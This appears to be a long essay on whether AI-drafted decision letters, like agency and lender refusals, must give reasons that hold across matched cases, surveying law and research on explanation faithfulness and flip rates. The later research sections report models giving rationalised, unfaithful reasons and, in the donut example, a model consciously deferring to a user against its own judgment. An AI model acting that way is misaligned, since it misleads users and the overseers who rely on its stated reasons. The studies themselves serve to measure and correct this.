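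So the second assessor's disagreement with the first was enough to justify the difference. Under *Fox*, an agency may also act on a new opinion, but in that case the new opinion became the policy for everyone. The second assessor's 25% figure didn't bind anyone, so the next assessor could have gone back to 10%.

Perry thinks Hickey should probably have won. He builds on the argument that when two decision-makers are equally likely to be right, fairness favours following the earlier one. Under his proposed rule, a claimant would have to show that an earlier official had treated a like case more favourably. The later official would then have to show that she was more likely to be right, because she had better evidence or was better at judging it. Perry points out that judges already compare the reliability of expert witnesses. In Hickey's case, both assessors were eminent barristers with much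 the same information, so he sees no reason to think the second was more likely to be right.

The rule is attractive for two assessors but harder to accept for two thousand caseworkers. If the caseworkers have similar training, hardly any could show that they were more likely to be right than the others. Whoever happened to decide first would then set the policy for the whole agency, perhaps after ten minutes with the file.

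An agency can avoid having its inconsistency treated as arbitrary if its leaders can overrule junior staff. The FCC's enforcement staff had originally cleared the broadcast in which Bono swore, because the word was fleeting and he wasn't describing anything sexual. The commissioners reversed that ruling and disowned similar ones. They also noted that only staff rulings and the Commission's own passing remarks had supported the old tolerance, and that the Commission had never decided the point. The Supreme Court was satisfied because the FCC had openly acknowledged the inconsistent decisions, including those by its staff. The Court therefore didn't need to decide whether the FCC could have ignored the staff rulings without comment.

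Leaders can also prevent inconsistency by giving every official the same standard, but this has legal risks of its own. The FDA faced them when e-cigarette companies returned to court after *Wages*. It had turned down over a million applications for flavoured products in 2021 alone. The FDA held the flavoured products at issue to a common standard, which required evidence that they helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. The companies said that two internal memoranda required staff to reject any application without such evidence.

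In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* that *Wages* prevented the companies from attacking the standard as arbitrary. But it vacated the refusals because the FDA should have published the standard as a proposal and invited comments before using it. In the court's view, a standard is a rule if it binds an agency to one course of action and applies to an open-ended group of people. The Supreme Court had expressly left this question open in *Wages*, and other appeals courts may answer it differently. If the Fifth Circuit is right, an agency may not always be able to make its officials consistent just by sending them a memorandum.

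### What the challenger wins

After *Grayscale*, the SEC did not have to approve the fund. It could have refused again if it had a better explanation. It could also have announced that it no longer trusted the CME's surveillance and stopped approving futures funds as well, if it had good reasons and considered the people who had relied on the old policy. Grayscale would have had no complaint about inconsistency in either case.

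Suppose human caseworkers at a federal benefits office had written the letters in Cases A and B. (Whether the same law covers letters written by software is a separate question.) The claimant in Case B could take the office to court and cite the letter from Case A. The office's lawyer might reply that the delay was long in Case B and short in Case A. But the letter in Case B mentioned only the earlier late claim, so this reason would come too late. The court would probably send the case back to the office. The office could then refuse him again in a new letter that cited his long delay, and this refusal could be lawful.

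## Does existing law demand consistency from AI decisions?

Suppose a language model wrote the letters in Cases A and B. The claimant in Case B would like a law that makes the office reconcile the two letters. Most laws that apply to AI decisions give her only a right to an explanation of her own case, and an explanation can satisfy that right while contradicting the one someone else received.

### When an agency's letter comes from a model

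The Administrative Procedure Act covers agency action however the agency prepared it. If a federal benefits office sends a letter that a model drafted, the reasons in the letter become the office's reasons, and the claimant can challenge them in court just as she could if a caseworker had written them. Many decisions could raise this issue. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) cites a government inventory in which federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

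But the claimant first has to find the other letter, and benefits letters are usually confidential, unlike the SEC's public orders on bitcoin futures funds. The office might also deny that the letter represents its position, because the D.C. Circuit has held that staff actions don't bind an agency unless the agency has endorsed them. A model's letter may have no more authority than a junior caseworker's. That argument seems weaker if the office chose the model, wrote its instructions and had it handle every claim, because the letters are then the closest thing the office has to a policy.

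Courts reviewed automated decisions before language models came into use. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge in Idaho held that a formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was so unreliable that using it violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged performance scores that a company had calculated with a secret formula. The judge let their due process claim proceed because they had no way to check the scores. The district had told teachers that correcting one score would require rerunning the calculation for everybody, which might change other scores. Both tools produced only numbers. When a model also writes the justification, a court may have to ask whether any official thought about it.

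### Officials who only approve

Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, worries that often none will. His *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025) describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI service in disputes over unemployment benefits. The tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends a ruling with its own analysis. A human referee signs the ruling if she agrees. If she disagrees, she revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy. The department hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Signing is easier than revising, and critics of the plan warned that a factual mistake the referee overlooked might survive an appeal, because a Nevada court can't substitute its judgment for hers.

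Pasquale would let computers handle simple, low-stakes matters, such as ticketing a driver filmed running a red light, but in many other cases he wants a human to work out the reasons. He draws on an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, about a proposed development on land that First Nations women considered sacred. The law required a minister to consider people's representations, but the minister relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to consider the representations himself. American courts put more weight on the explanation than on the thinking behind it, so a polished letter written without any thought about the case might do better there.

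Neither approach requires consistency across cases, since a referee could think hard about two files and still contradict herself. But contradictions could help enforce the Australian duty. Pasquale concedes that it is hard to tell afterwards whether an official considered the arguments or merely approved a machine's answer to them. If a referee has signed two letters that rank the same factors in opposite orders, that is some evidence that she wasn't reading closely.

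British and Australian law also has a rule that could work against consistency. People can challenge an official who relies so heavily on technology that she doesn't exercise her own discretion. An office that ordered its staff to repeat the system's earlier reasons, whatever a new claimant said, would risk such a challenge. But English courts let an authority follow a policy if it will listen to anyone with something new to say. The standard for AI rationales similarly allows for relevant differences.

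### Refusing credit

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to state the specific, principal reasons if the applicant asks for them. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failing score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness.

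This requires true reasons, and it applies to each applicant separately. However, for lenders that use scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable methods of choosing which reasons to disclose, and both compare the applicant with others. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

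Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for the length of her credit history:

| | Her points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Credit history | 10 | 15 | 30 |

Her main weakness under the first method is income, where she is 10 points short, compared with 5 for credit history. Under the second method, it is credit history, where she is 20 points short, compared with 12 for income. A lender that changed methods in June could give two identical applicants different leading reasons, and both letters could be lawful.

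The same regulation does contain a rule that compares applicants. It forbids discrimination, defined as treating an applicant less favourably than others, but only on certain grounds, such as race, sex or age. If a lender overlooks one applicant's missed payment and refuses another for the same thing, the second has no claim under this rule unless one of those grounds explains the difference. She may still be able to use the inconsistency as evidence that one of them does.

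### The ten-euro phone contract

European data-protection law comes closer to demanding that reasons hold across cases. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". One Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't provided it, and another asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to do. The CJEU answered in case C-203/22, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

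According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. Stating general principles isn't enough either, because the information must concern the individual case, according to *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* from the privacy blog datenschutz-notizen. The ruling also addresses a kind of inconsistency within a single case. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, if the company told the customer a different result from the one its profiling produced, it has to account for the actual result.

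The court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the office tells the claimant in Case B that it would have excused him had his delay been short, it is also predicting how it would treat anybody else with his file and a short delay, including the claimant in Case A, whom it did excuse. If it refuses the next person with the same file and a short delay, either the explanation was wrong or something has changed since. An overseer could test these predictions against real decisions. But the court did not require such explanations in every case or give customers a right to see other people's results.

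The ruling did describe a procedure that could help. If a company believes the information it owes a customer contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An authority could therefore compare two files that neither customer is allowed to read, if the comparison counts as part of the explanation, which the ruling leaves open. The right may also change, since a proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026).

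### Article 86 and its starting date

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly cover those that a machine makes alone, though the CJEU treats a credit score as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to apply more widely. The amended text, which the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes as *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used to decide who gets essential services. If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand an explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

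It is hard to tell whether anyone can use this right yet. The Austrian social ministry's manual, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave the right's starting date as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, later postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general starting date stayed the same. For systems in Annex III, the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its wording it has applied since August 2026.

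A deployer can argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. The claimant can answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have said so if they wanted to postpone Article 86. The deployer's other reply is harder to answer. For most high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III rules start, the amended Act applies only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change, so a claimant whose benefits office keeps its current system may have to wait until then.

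Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, thinks this excludes cases covered by the GDPR's right to an explanation. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that both rights should follow the CJEU's reasoning, and that an explanation must let people recognise discrimination and decide whether to complain. The need to recognise discrimination is probably the best argument for reading Article 86 as requiring a comparison with other cases, because people can't spot unequal treatment from their own files alone. But BEUC doesn't call for a comparison, and the contents it lists for an explanation, such as the data used and how they led to the outcome, all concern the person's own case.

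### Explanations made to order

All these rights assume that the explanation gives the real reasons. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) doubt that the usual methods of explaining AI can do this. These methods use a separate program to explain a model's prediction after the model has made it. They call such programs "insincere-by-design" and object that the explanations are not unique, are not sincere and come after the fact. People therefore can't safely use them to plan, to learn the actual reasons for a decision or to judge whether anyone deserves blame.

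If several explanations fit the same decision equally well, a conflict between two letters may come from the explaining program rather than the system that decided. The office could have applied one policy throughout and still sent the two letters in Cases A and B. The reverse could happen too, with a tidy set of letters hiding erratic decisions. (How well language models' own rationales match their decisions is the subject of the next section.)

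Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models, which people can follow directly, such as a short decision tree or a formula that adds up points. They admit that these models are sometimes less accurate, and they want lawmakers to face that choice openly. Interpretable models also help with consistency. A points formula, for example, applies the same weights to every file, so a reason taken directly from it for one claimant also holds for the next.

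### Checking the system or the record

Caputo proposes that courts check how well an agency has audited its AI, a standard he calls "deference to audit". The agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, which would become part of the record that a court reviews. The agency would also have to test its systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Caputo expects this to cost less than reviewing every decision separately, because one evaluation can cover many decisions.

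An audit like this could find contradictions that no claimant could, since the auditor can see all the letters. Whoever set the audit's standards would decide whether it tested for contradictory reasons. But if the audit found 98% of letters sound and the court deferred to it, a claimant might have trouble getting anyone to look at the two conflicting letters in her own case. Caputo also proposes a test for when a model update amounts to a change in the rule it applies, which would require the agency to follow a formal process. An office then could not silently change its policy by installing a new version.

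Such an audit needs records informative enough to compare. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues that a decision record should be true and should let a reader who has only the record and the items it cites explain the decision, see what others may rely on it for, work it out again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions that a record should answer, then tests them on the reasons that online platforms must submit to an EU database when they restrict users' content. The database's format covers four of the questions fully, two partly and four not at all. Brandes also checked a language model's coding of 25 real statements, 18 of which had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule. If a platform cites its spam rule without saying what made a post spam, the next user has no stated reason to hold the platform to.

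Software can check only part of this. Brandes damaged three invented records in 164 ways, and the basic format check caught only the deleted required fields. It accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were blank. A false record passed all four checks he defined. But comparing records can sometimes reveal problems that checking each one separately can't, as with the letters in Cases A and B.

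### What an overseer could use today

Public bodies face the clearest duties to justify differences between cases. American courts can enforce such a duty against a federal agency whether a person or an AI model drafted the decision letter. The EU's general principle of equal treatment requires EU institutions, and national authorities carrying out EU law, to treat comparable situations alike unless they can objectively justify the difference. That principle would often not apply to a benefits claim under purely national law.

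Private companies have no comparable duty outside discrimination law. But American lenders must disclose the factors they actually considered, and companies under the GDPR must describe the principles they actually applied. If a lender tells an applicant that a missed payment always leads to refusal, but its files show that it approved an identical applicant, the explanation was probably inaccurate. A regulator could act on that inaccuracy under existing rules without first establishing a right to consistency.

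Checking decisions for consistency would require the files. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications and any written statement of reasons for 25 months, so an American regulator has records to compare. Applicants don't see other people's letters. Similarly, the claimant in Case B may have a good argument based on the letter in Case A but never learn that the letter exists.

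## Do an AI's stated reasons predict its next decision?

The letter in Case A helps the claimant in Case B only if "because of the hospital stay" also applies to other people who have been in hospital. The reasons human officials give usually do apply to other cases. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), Frederick Schauer observed that a reason is normally broader than the decision it supports, a point that Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) take up in *The Case Against Explainability*. An official who refuses a permit because the building would be too tall has relied on a principle about tall buildings, and so has committed herself to refusing the next one of the same height unless she can find a difference. If she wants to avoid that commitment, she does better to give no reason.

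Other people can hold her to that commitment and use it to predict what she will do. Researchers have recently run quite a few experiments on whether people can predict an AI system's decisions from its stated reasons.

### Why people keep to their reasons

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), Uwe Peters, a philosopher of AI (not the Peters who criticizes equality), argues that giving a reason changes how people behave afterwards. His best evidence comes from experiments that other scholars cite to show how poorly people know their own minds. Researchers showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to present the rejected photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap and gave sincere reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

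Peters is interested in how people later acted on reasons they had at first invented. When the researchers offered the same two faces again, people tended to pick the one they had defended. In a similar experiment about policy statements, people still held the switched opinions a week later, especially if they had given reasons for them.

Peters thinks people keep to their stated reasons largely because of social pressure. If a recruiter rejects one applicant for lack of experience and soon afterwards doesn't count it against another, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. He says such complaints are fairly rare and infers that people mostly live up to their reasons. That inference seems weak, because complaints are also rare where nobody can compare the decisions, as with confidential benefits letters.

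Peters contrasts people with add-on programs that explain the output of a separate classifier. Suppose a classifier predicts reoffending from ethnicity, which correlates with age in the records. The explaining program may report that the classifier relied on age. A human who gave age as her reason might start to rely on it, but the classifier won't, because nothing passes from the explaining program back to it. Peters thinks such feedback would also make a complex classifier redundant, since a simple explanation could then determine the decisions.

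His example also shows that a reason can predict decisions without being faithful. As long as age and ethnicity are correlated, the false explanation "because of age" will predict the classifier's decisions fairly well.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues make a similar argument about the law. They argue that the duty to give reasons mainly affects the decision-maker, by slowing her down and making her consider her reputation, her colleagues' opinion and the risk of an appeal. They find four purposes behind the duty: better decisions, due process, respect for the people on both sides, and the authority of the decision-maker. They argue that explanations from AI systems serve only the last of these well, and they worry that a fluent explanation can lead people to accept a decision even when nothing has disciplined how it was made.

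A language model that both decides and explains doesn't quite fit either argument. The reason it gives can influence what it writes next in the same conversation, but an office would normally start a new conversation for each case. The model that decides Case B then has no access to the letter from Case A unless somebody includes it.

### Predicting the next answer

Nobody can look up a model's real reason and compare it with the stated one, so researchers often test whether the stated reason helps an observer predict the model's answer to a changed case. They call this counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether dolphins swim. The model answers yes, saying that all aquatic animals swim, so the user will expect it to say yes for starfish. If the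 model answers no, it is right about starfish, but its explanation has misled the user about how it answers questions.

They score explanations on generality, which is how varied the cases are that an explanation applies to, and precision, which is how often the predictions based on it come true. In Schauer's terms, generality measures how much a reason commits the speaker to, and precision measures how well the speaker keeps that commitment.

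For GPT-4 Turbo, precision was between 0.81 and 0.89 when the model explained how it summarised news stories, but only 0.51 to 0.59 when it explained medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues also ran a check on their method, in which they gave the model its original explanation along with the new case. Precision rose to 1.00. So GPT-4 Turbo could follow its stated reasons perfectly well when they were in front of it. (Whether supplying earlier decisions works as a remedy is a question for a later section.)

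The experiment closest to a benefits office comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions and asked for a judgment with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to quit. Each model also explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, which usually came from the same real dataset and differed in at most two features. They predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

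(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, their error rate falls from 30% to 21%. That is a 30% reduction, so the score is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped on average, but even with the best model's explanations, predictors made almost two thirds as many errors as they did without them.

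Randomness accounts for some of the remaining shortfall. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers and different explanations for the same input, so a single run proves little. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect for two models. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8%, because the model did not always give that answer. The actual score was 35.6%, so randomness does not explain most of the shortfall.

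Explanations helped much more on some subjects than on others, removing 42.8% of the errors in diabetes cases but only 6% in moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it left all five predictors wrong. The rate of such explanations was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model.

### What people get from an explanation

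Those predictors were language models, and people seem to benefit less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions that require some inference, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and several variations on each. Explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 raised a weaker model's accuracy in predicting their answers by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. Some of that gain may come from the predictors guessing more often, since they could decline to make a prediction.

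Hong and Roth also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, which could be noise. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. A claimant who reads a clear, well-written letter may likewise become much surer of what the office will do next time without predicting it any better.

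The kind of explanation matters as well. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared reasons that models wrote for themselves with lists of the sentences or words that had most influenced the answer, according to a separate program. They tested three small models on questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to its accuracy:

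| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A decision letter most resembles the explanation given after the answer, which helped little. Even when GPT-4o-mini turned the influential evidence into a fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points.

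The success of step-by-step reasoning overstates how much it reveals about the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning added 24 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama, but it still added 18.2 on average when GPT-5-mini was predicting the other two models. Most of what GPT-5-mini learned was about the passage and would have helped it predict any model. The gap between the two kinds of self-written reason may be specific to small models or to this task, since Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions whether they used the reasoning or the explanation meant for users.

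### Arguments that change sides

GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading explanations. In the dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it carried on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to carry on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way.

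Like the Commission's reasons in *Westar*, the stated principle applies equally to both versions. The only difference was the sex of the victims, which the explanation had not given as a reason. It would be natural to suspect that models hide their use of such features, but Mayne and colleagues found little sign of this elsewhere. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex and age did not. (How often decisions themselves change with features like these is the subject of the next section.)

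Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested 15 models for conflicting arguments using 4,834 pairs of factual questions. Each pair made the same comparison in opposite directions, so giving the same answer to both questions was a contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered no when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, this time reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126 of 200.

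To exclude ordinary mistakes, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. The rate was 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with limited extended thinking, had two such pairs, or 0.04%.

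Arcuschin and colleagues think the models were more likely rationalising, partly because some of the lean was detectable in a model's internal state before its reasoning began. They also consider it possible that the rewording led the models to recall different facts and reason honestly from those.

The low rates are encouraging for factual questions, but they may not extend to benefits claims. A model that has learned where India is can answer both questions correctly without following any earlier argument. When a benefits rule leaves the result open, there is no such fact to keep the answers consistent. Mayne and colleagues add that tests that rely on model errors detect less as models improve, whether or not the explanations have become more faithful.

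### Naming the wrong factor

A contradiction between two reasons doesn't reveal which factor really drove either decision. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tried to infer the driver from behaviour. They had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one set of problems the options were drugs, each with a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. From thousands of choices they estimated a weight for each attribute:

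log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Each d is the number of levels by which drug A is ahead on an attribute, from −2 to 2, and each b is that attribute's weight (b₀ is any general preference for the option labelled A). The inferred driver is the attribute whose weight times difference gives the chosen drug the most support. For example, suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If the chosen drug is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, the inferred driver is safety, because it contributes 2 and efficacy contributes 1.5.

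The weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems. In 61% of cases, the model named the attribute inferred to have driven its choice. Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes gave nearly equal support. The model named a different attribute in 42% of those cases, compared with 11% of cases where one attribute was clearly ahead. The models hardly ever named the irrelevant attributes that Freedman and Toni had planted, such as the symmetry of the packaging.

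Freedman and Toni then took 314 cases in which the stated and inferred drivers differed, and removed one or the other from the problem. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36% for the stated driver. When they gave both options a medium value on the attribute instead of removing it, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%. The inferred driver was clearly the better guide to the models' choices. The stated driver may often have mattered too, but some of those changes could be ordinary variation, because the models sometimes chose differently when only the order of the information changed.

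If the benefits system works like this, its letters will be least reliable in close cases, where a hospital stay and a short delay both helped the claim but the letter gives only one as the reason. The next claimant is also most likely to need the letter in these cases.

### Training models to explain themselves

A developer can reward a model when its reasons fit its behaviour, which supplies the feedback that Uwe Peters found missing. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B for reasoning that let another model predict their answers to changed questions. In some experiments, they changed the question by removing a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In these experiments, training raised the monitoring score by about 35 points. The score combines how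 often a monitor spots a hint's influence with how often it avoids false alarms.

In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and said she thought it wasn't. After training, gpt-oss-120b still deferred to the user, but its reasoning now showed this. It reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered that it wasn't.

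The gain was only about 2 points when the changed questions were ordinary variations without hints. On some datasets it came from answers becoming easier to predict, with no improvement in the reasoning. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between the two kinds of training, so learning to acknowledge hints doesn't teach a model to explain itself in general. Benefits claims look much more like the ordinary variations than like the questions with hints.

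In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained on a wider range of behaviour. Their software finds odd responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to identify the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. After the software renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

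Researchers used such experiments to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Without training, the models were very bad at this. When asked whether they would have judged a personal quarrel differently if the user had not given an opinion, the small model always answered yes and the large one always answered no. Training improved both, even on kinds of prompt it had not covered, though neither was clearly better than Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted their behaviour by reading the same transcripts.

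Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write open-ended explanations, which are closer to a decision letter. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the model's behaviour. An office that trained its system to write more precise letters could therefore make them worse for the lawyers and auditors best able to use them.

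Researchers disagree about whether models have any special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on identical data about one of them. The other model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The tests differ enough that both results could be right. Either way, another model could have supplied most of what a self-explanation offers.

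### Holding the office to its letters

Given these results, a claimant has little reason to plan around the reasons stated in a letter. Stated reasons improve predictions on average, but they are sometimes badly misleading, and readers can't easily tell when. None of the experiments tested explanations from the leading models at the end of 2026. Those explanations may do better, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between size and score among commercial models.

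Giving a reason, however, obliges Schauer's official to be consistent, even if she is hard to predict. A model can't feel that obligation, but the office that sends its letters can accept it and compare each draft refusal with earlier letters before posting it. The pressure that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find missing would then fall on the office's staff. It would come too late to make the model consider the file more carefully, but it could still stop the second letter from contradicting the first.

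Holding the office to its stated reason could bind it to a reason that was never true. If the short delay decided Case A, enforcing "because of the hospital stay" would give the office a policy nobody had chosen. But if the office could disown any letter that became inconvenient, its letters would commit it to nothing. A fair compromise would hold the office to the stated reason unless it can show, by testing the system, that something else determined the decision. The office would then have to correct the letter and apply the real reason to later claimants.

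The obvious test in Case A is to remove the short delay from the file and run it again. Without the delay, the file is the same as the one in Case B, which the system refused. One run could be a fluke, so the office should repeat the test before deciding which of the two letters to correct.

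## How consistently do AI systems decide matched cases?

A matched pair is two cases that are identical except for one chosen feature. The office creates one when it takes the short delay out of the file in Case A and runs the system again. The delay is supposed to matter, so a different decision would show how the system works but would not reveal a fault. Researchers more often change something that should not matter, such as a person's name, and report the flip rate, the share of matched pairs in which the decision changes. If the office submits 200 files under two surnames each and the decision changes for 12 of them, the flip rate is 6%.

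### Why a flip rate needs a baseline

That 6% may have nothing to do with surnames, because a language model can give different answers to the same file. Researchers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in the model's choice of words, but some usually remains.

Consistency varies by model. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), researchers asked models ten times to predict the same person's answer to a survey question. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.970 and 0.984 on two questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.600 and 0.769. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3.5 Flash judged legal contracts repeatedly, it disagreed with itself in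 6 of 90 comparisons under one set of conditions and in 9 of 90 under another. The same paper notes that a model that repeats the same mistake every time also counts as consistent.

A flip rate therefore needs a baseline, the rate at which decisions change when nothing substantive changes in the case. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, estimated one from 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, such as "significant" for "substantial". About 5% of the decisions changed. Against that baseline, the office's 6% would be weak evidence that surnames matter.

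### Names, credentials and courtrooms

Basu and Chakraborty prepared 3,000 pairs of short cases in ten fields, including hiring, lending and criminal justice. In February 2026 they tested 11 models on about 300 pairs each. In some pairs, the cases differed in a person's name or race, for example James Smith in one and Jamal Washington in the other. In others, one case cited a Harvard study and the other a community college study, or one gave a 95% survival rate and the other a 5% death rate.

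| Feature changed | Average flip rate | Highest rate in any field |
|---|---|---|
| Name or other demographic detail | 2.2% | 4.7% (finance and content moderation) |
| Credentials | 5.8% | 22.6% (finance) |
| Phrasing | 5.0% | 20.4% (finance) |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that credentials and phrasing sway models more than demographic details do. The averages support this only weakly, since control pairs flipped about as often. The finance results and the 10.9% flip rate for credentials in hiring support it much more strongly. Changing names did not produce more flips than the baseline in any field.

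Credentials may also be relevant. In one finance pair, the same recommendation to buy a share came either from JP Morgan's top analyst or from an amateur investor's blog. A sensible investor might trust the analyst more, so a different decision is a fault only if someone has already decided that the source should not count. Restating a survival rate as a death rate is a cleaner test, because both statements give the same information.

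A single 5% baseline also can't suit every model, because flip rates ranged from 1.1% of pairs for GLM-5 to 7.7% for Qwen3-32B. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B each flipped in 1.3% of their pairs, and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%. A model that rarely flips could treat names unequally in 4% of cases and still appear to be within the noise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

Invented cases may also make models look better than they are. When Basu and Chakraborty built pairs from real criminal records in the COMPAS data, GPT-5.2 decided the two cases differently in 7.5% of 200 pairs that varied a name or race, compared with 2% for the invented cases. The margin of error runs from 4.6% to 12%, which includes the baseline.

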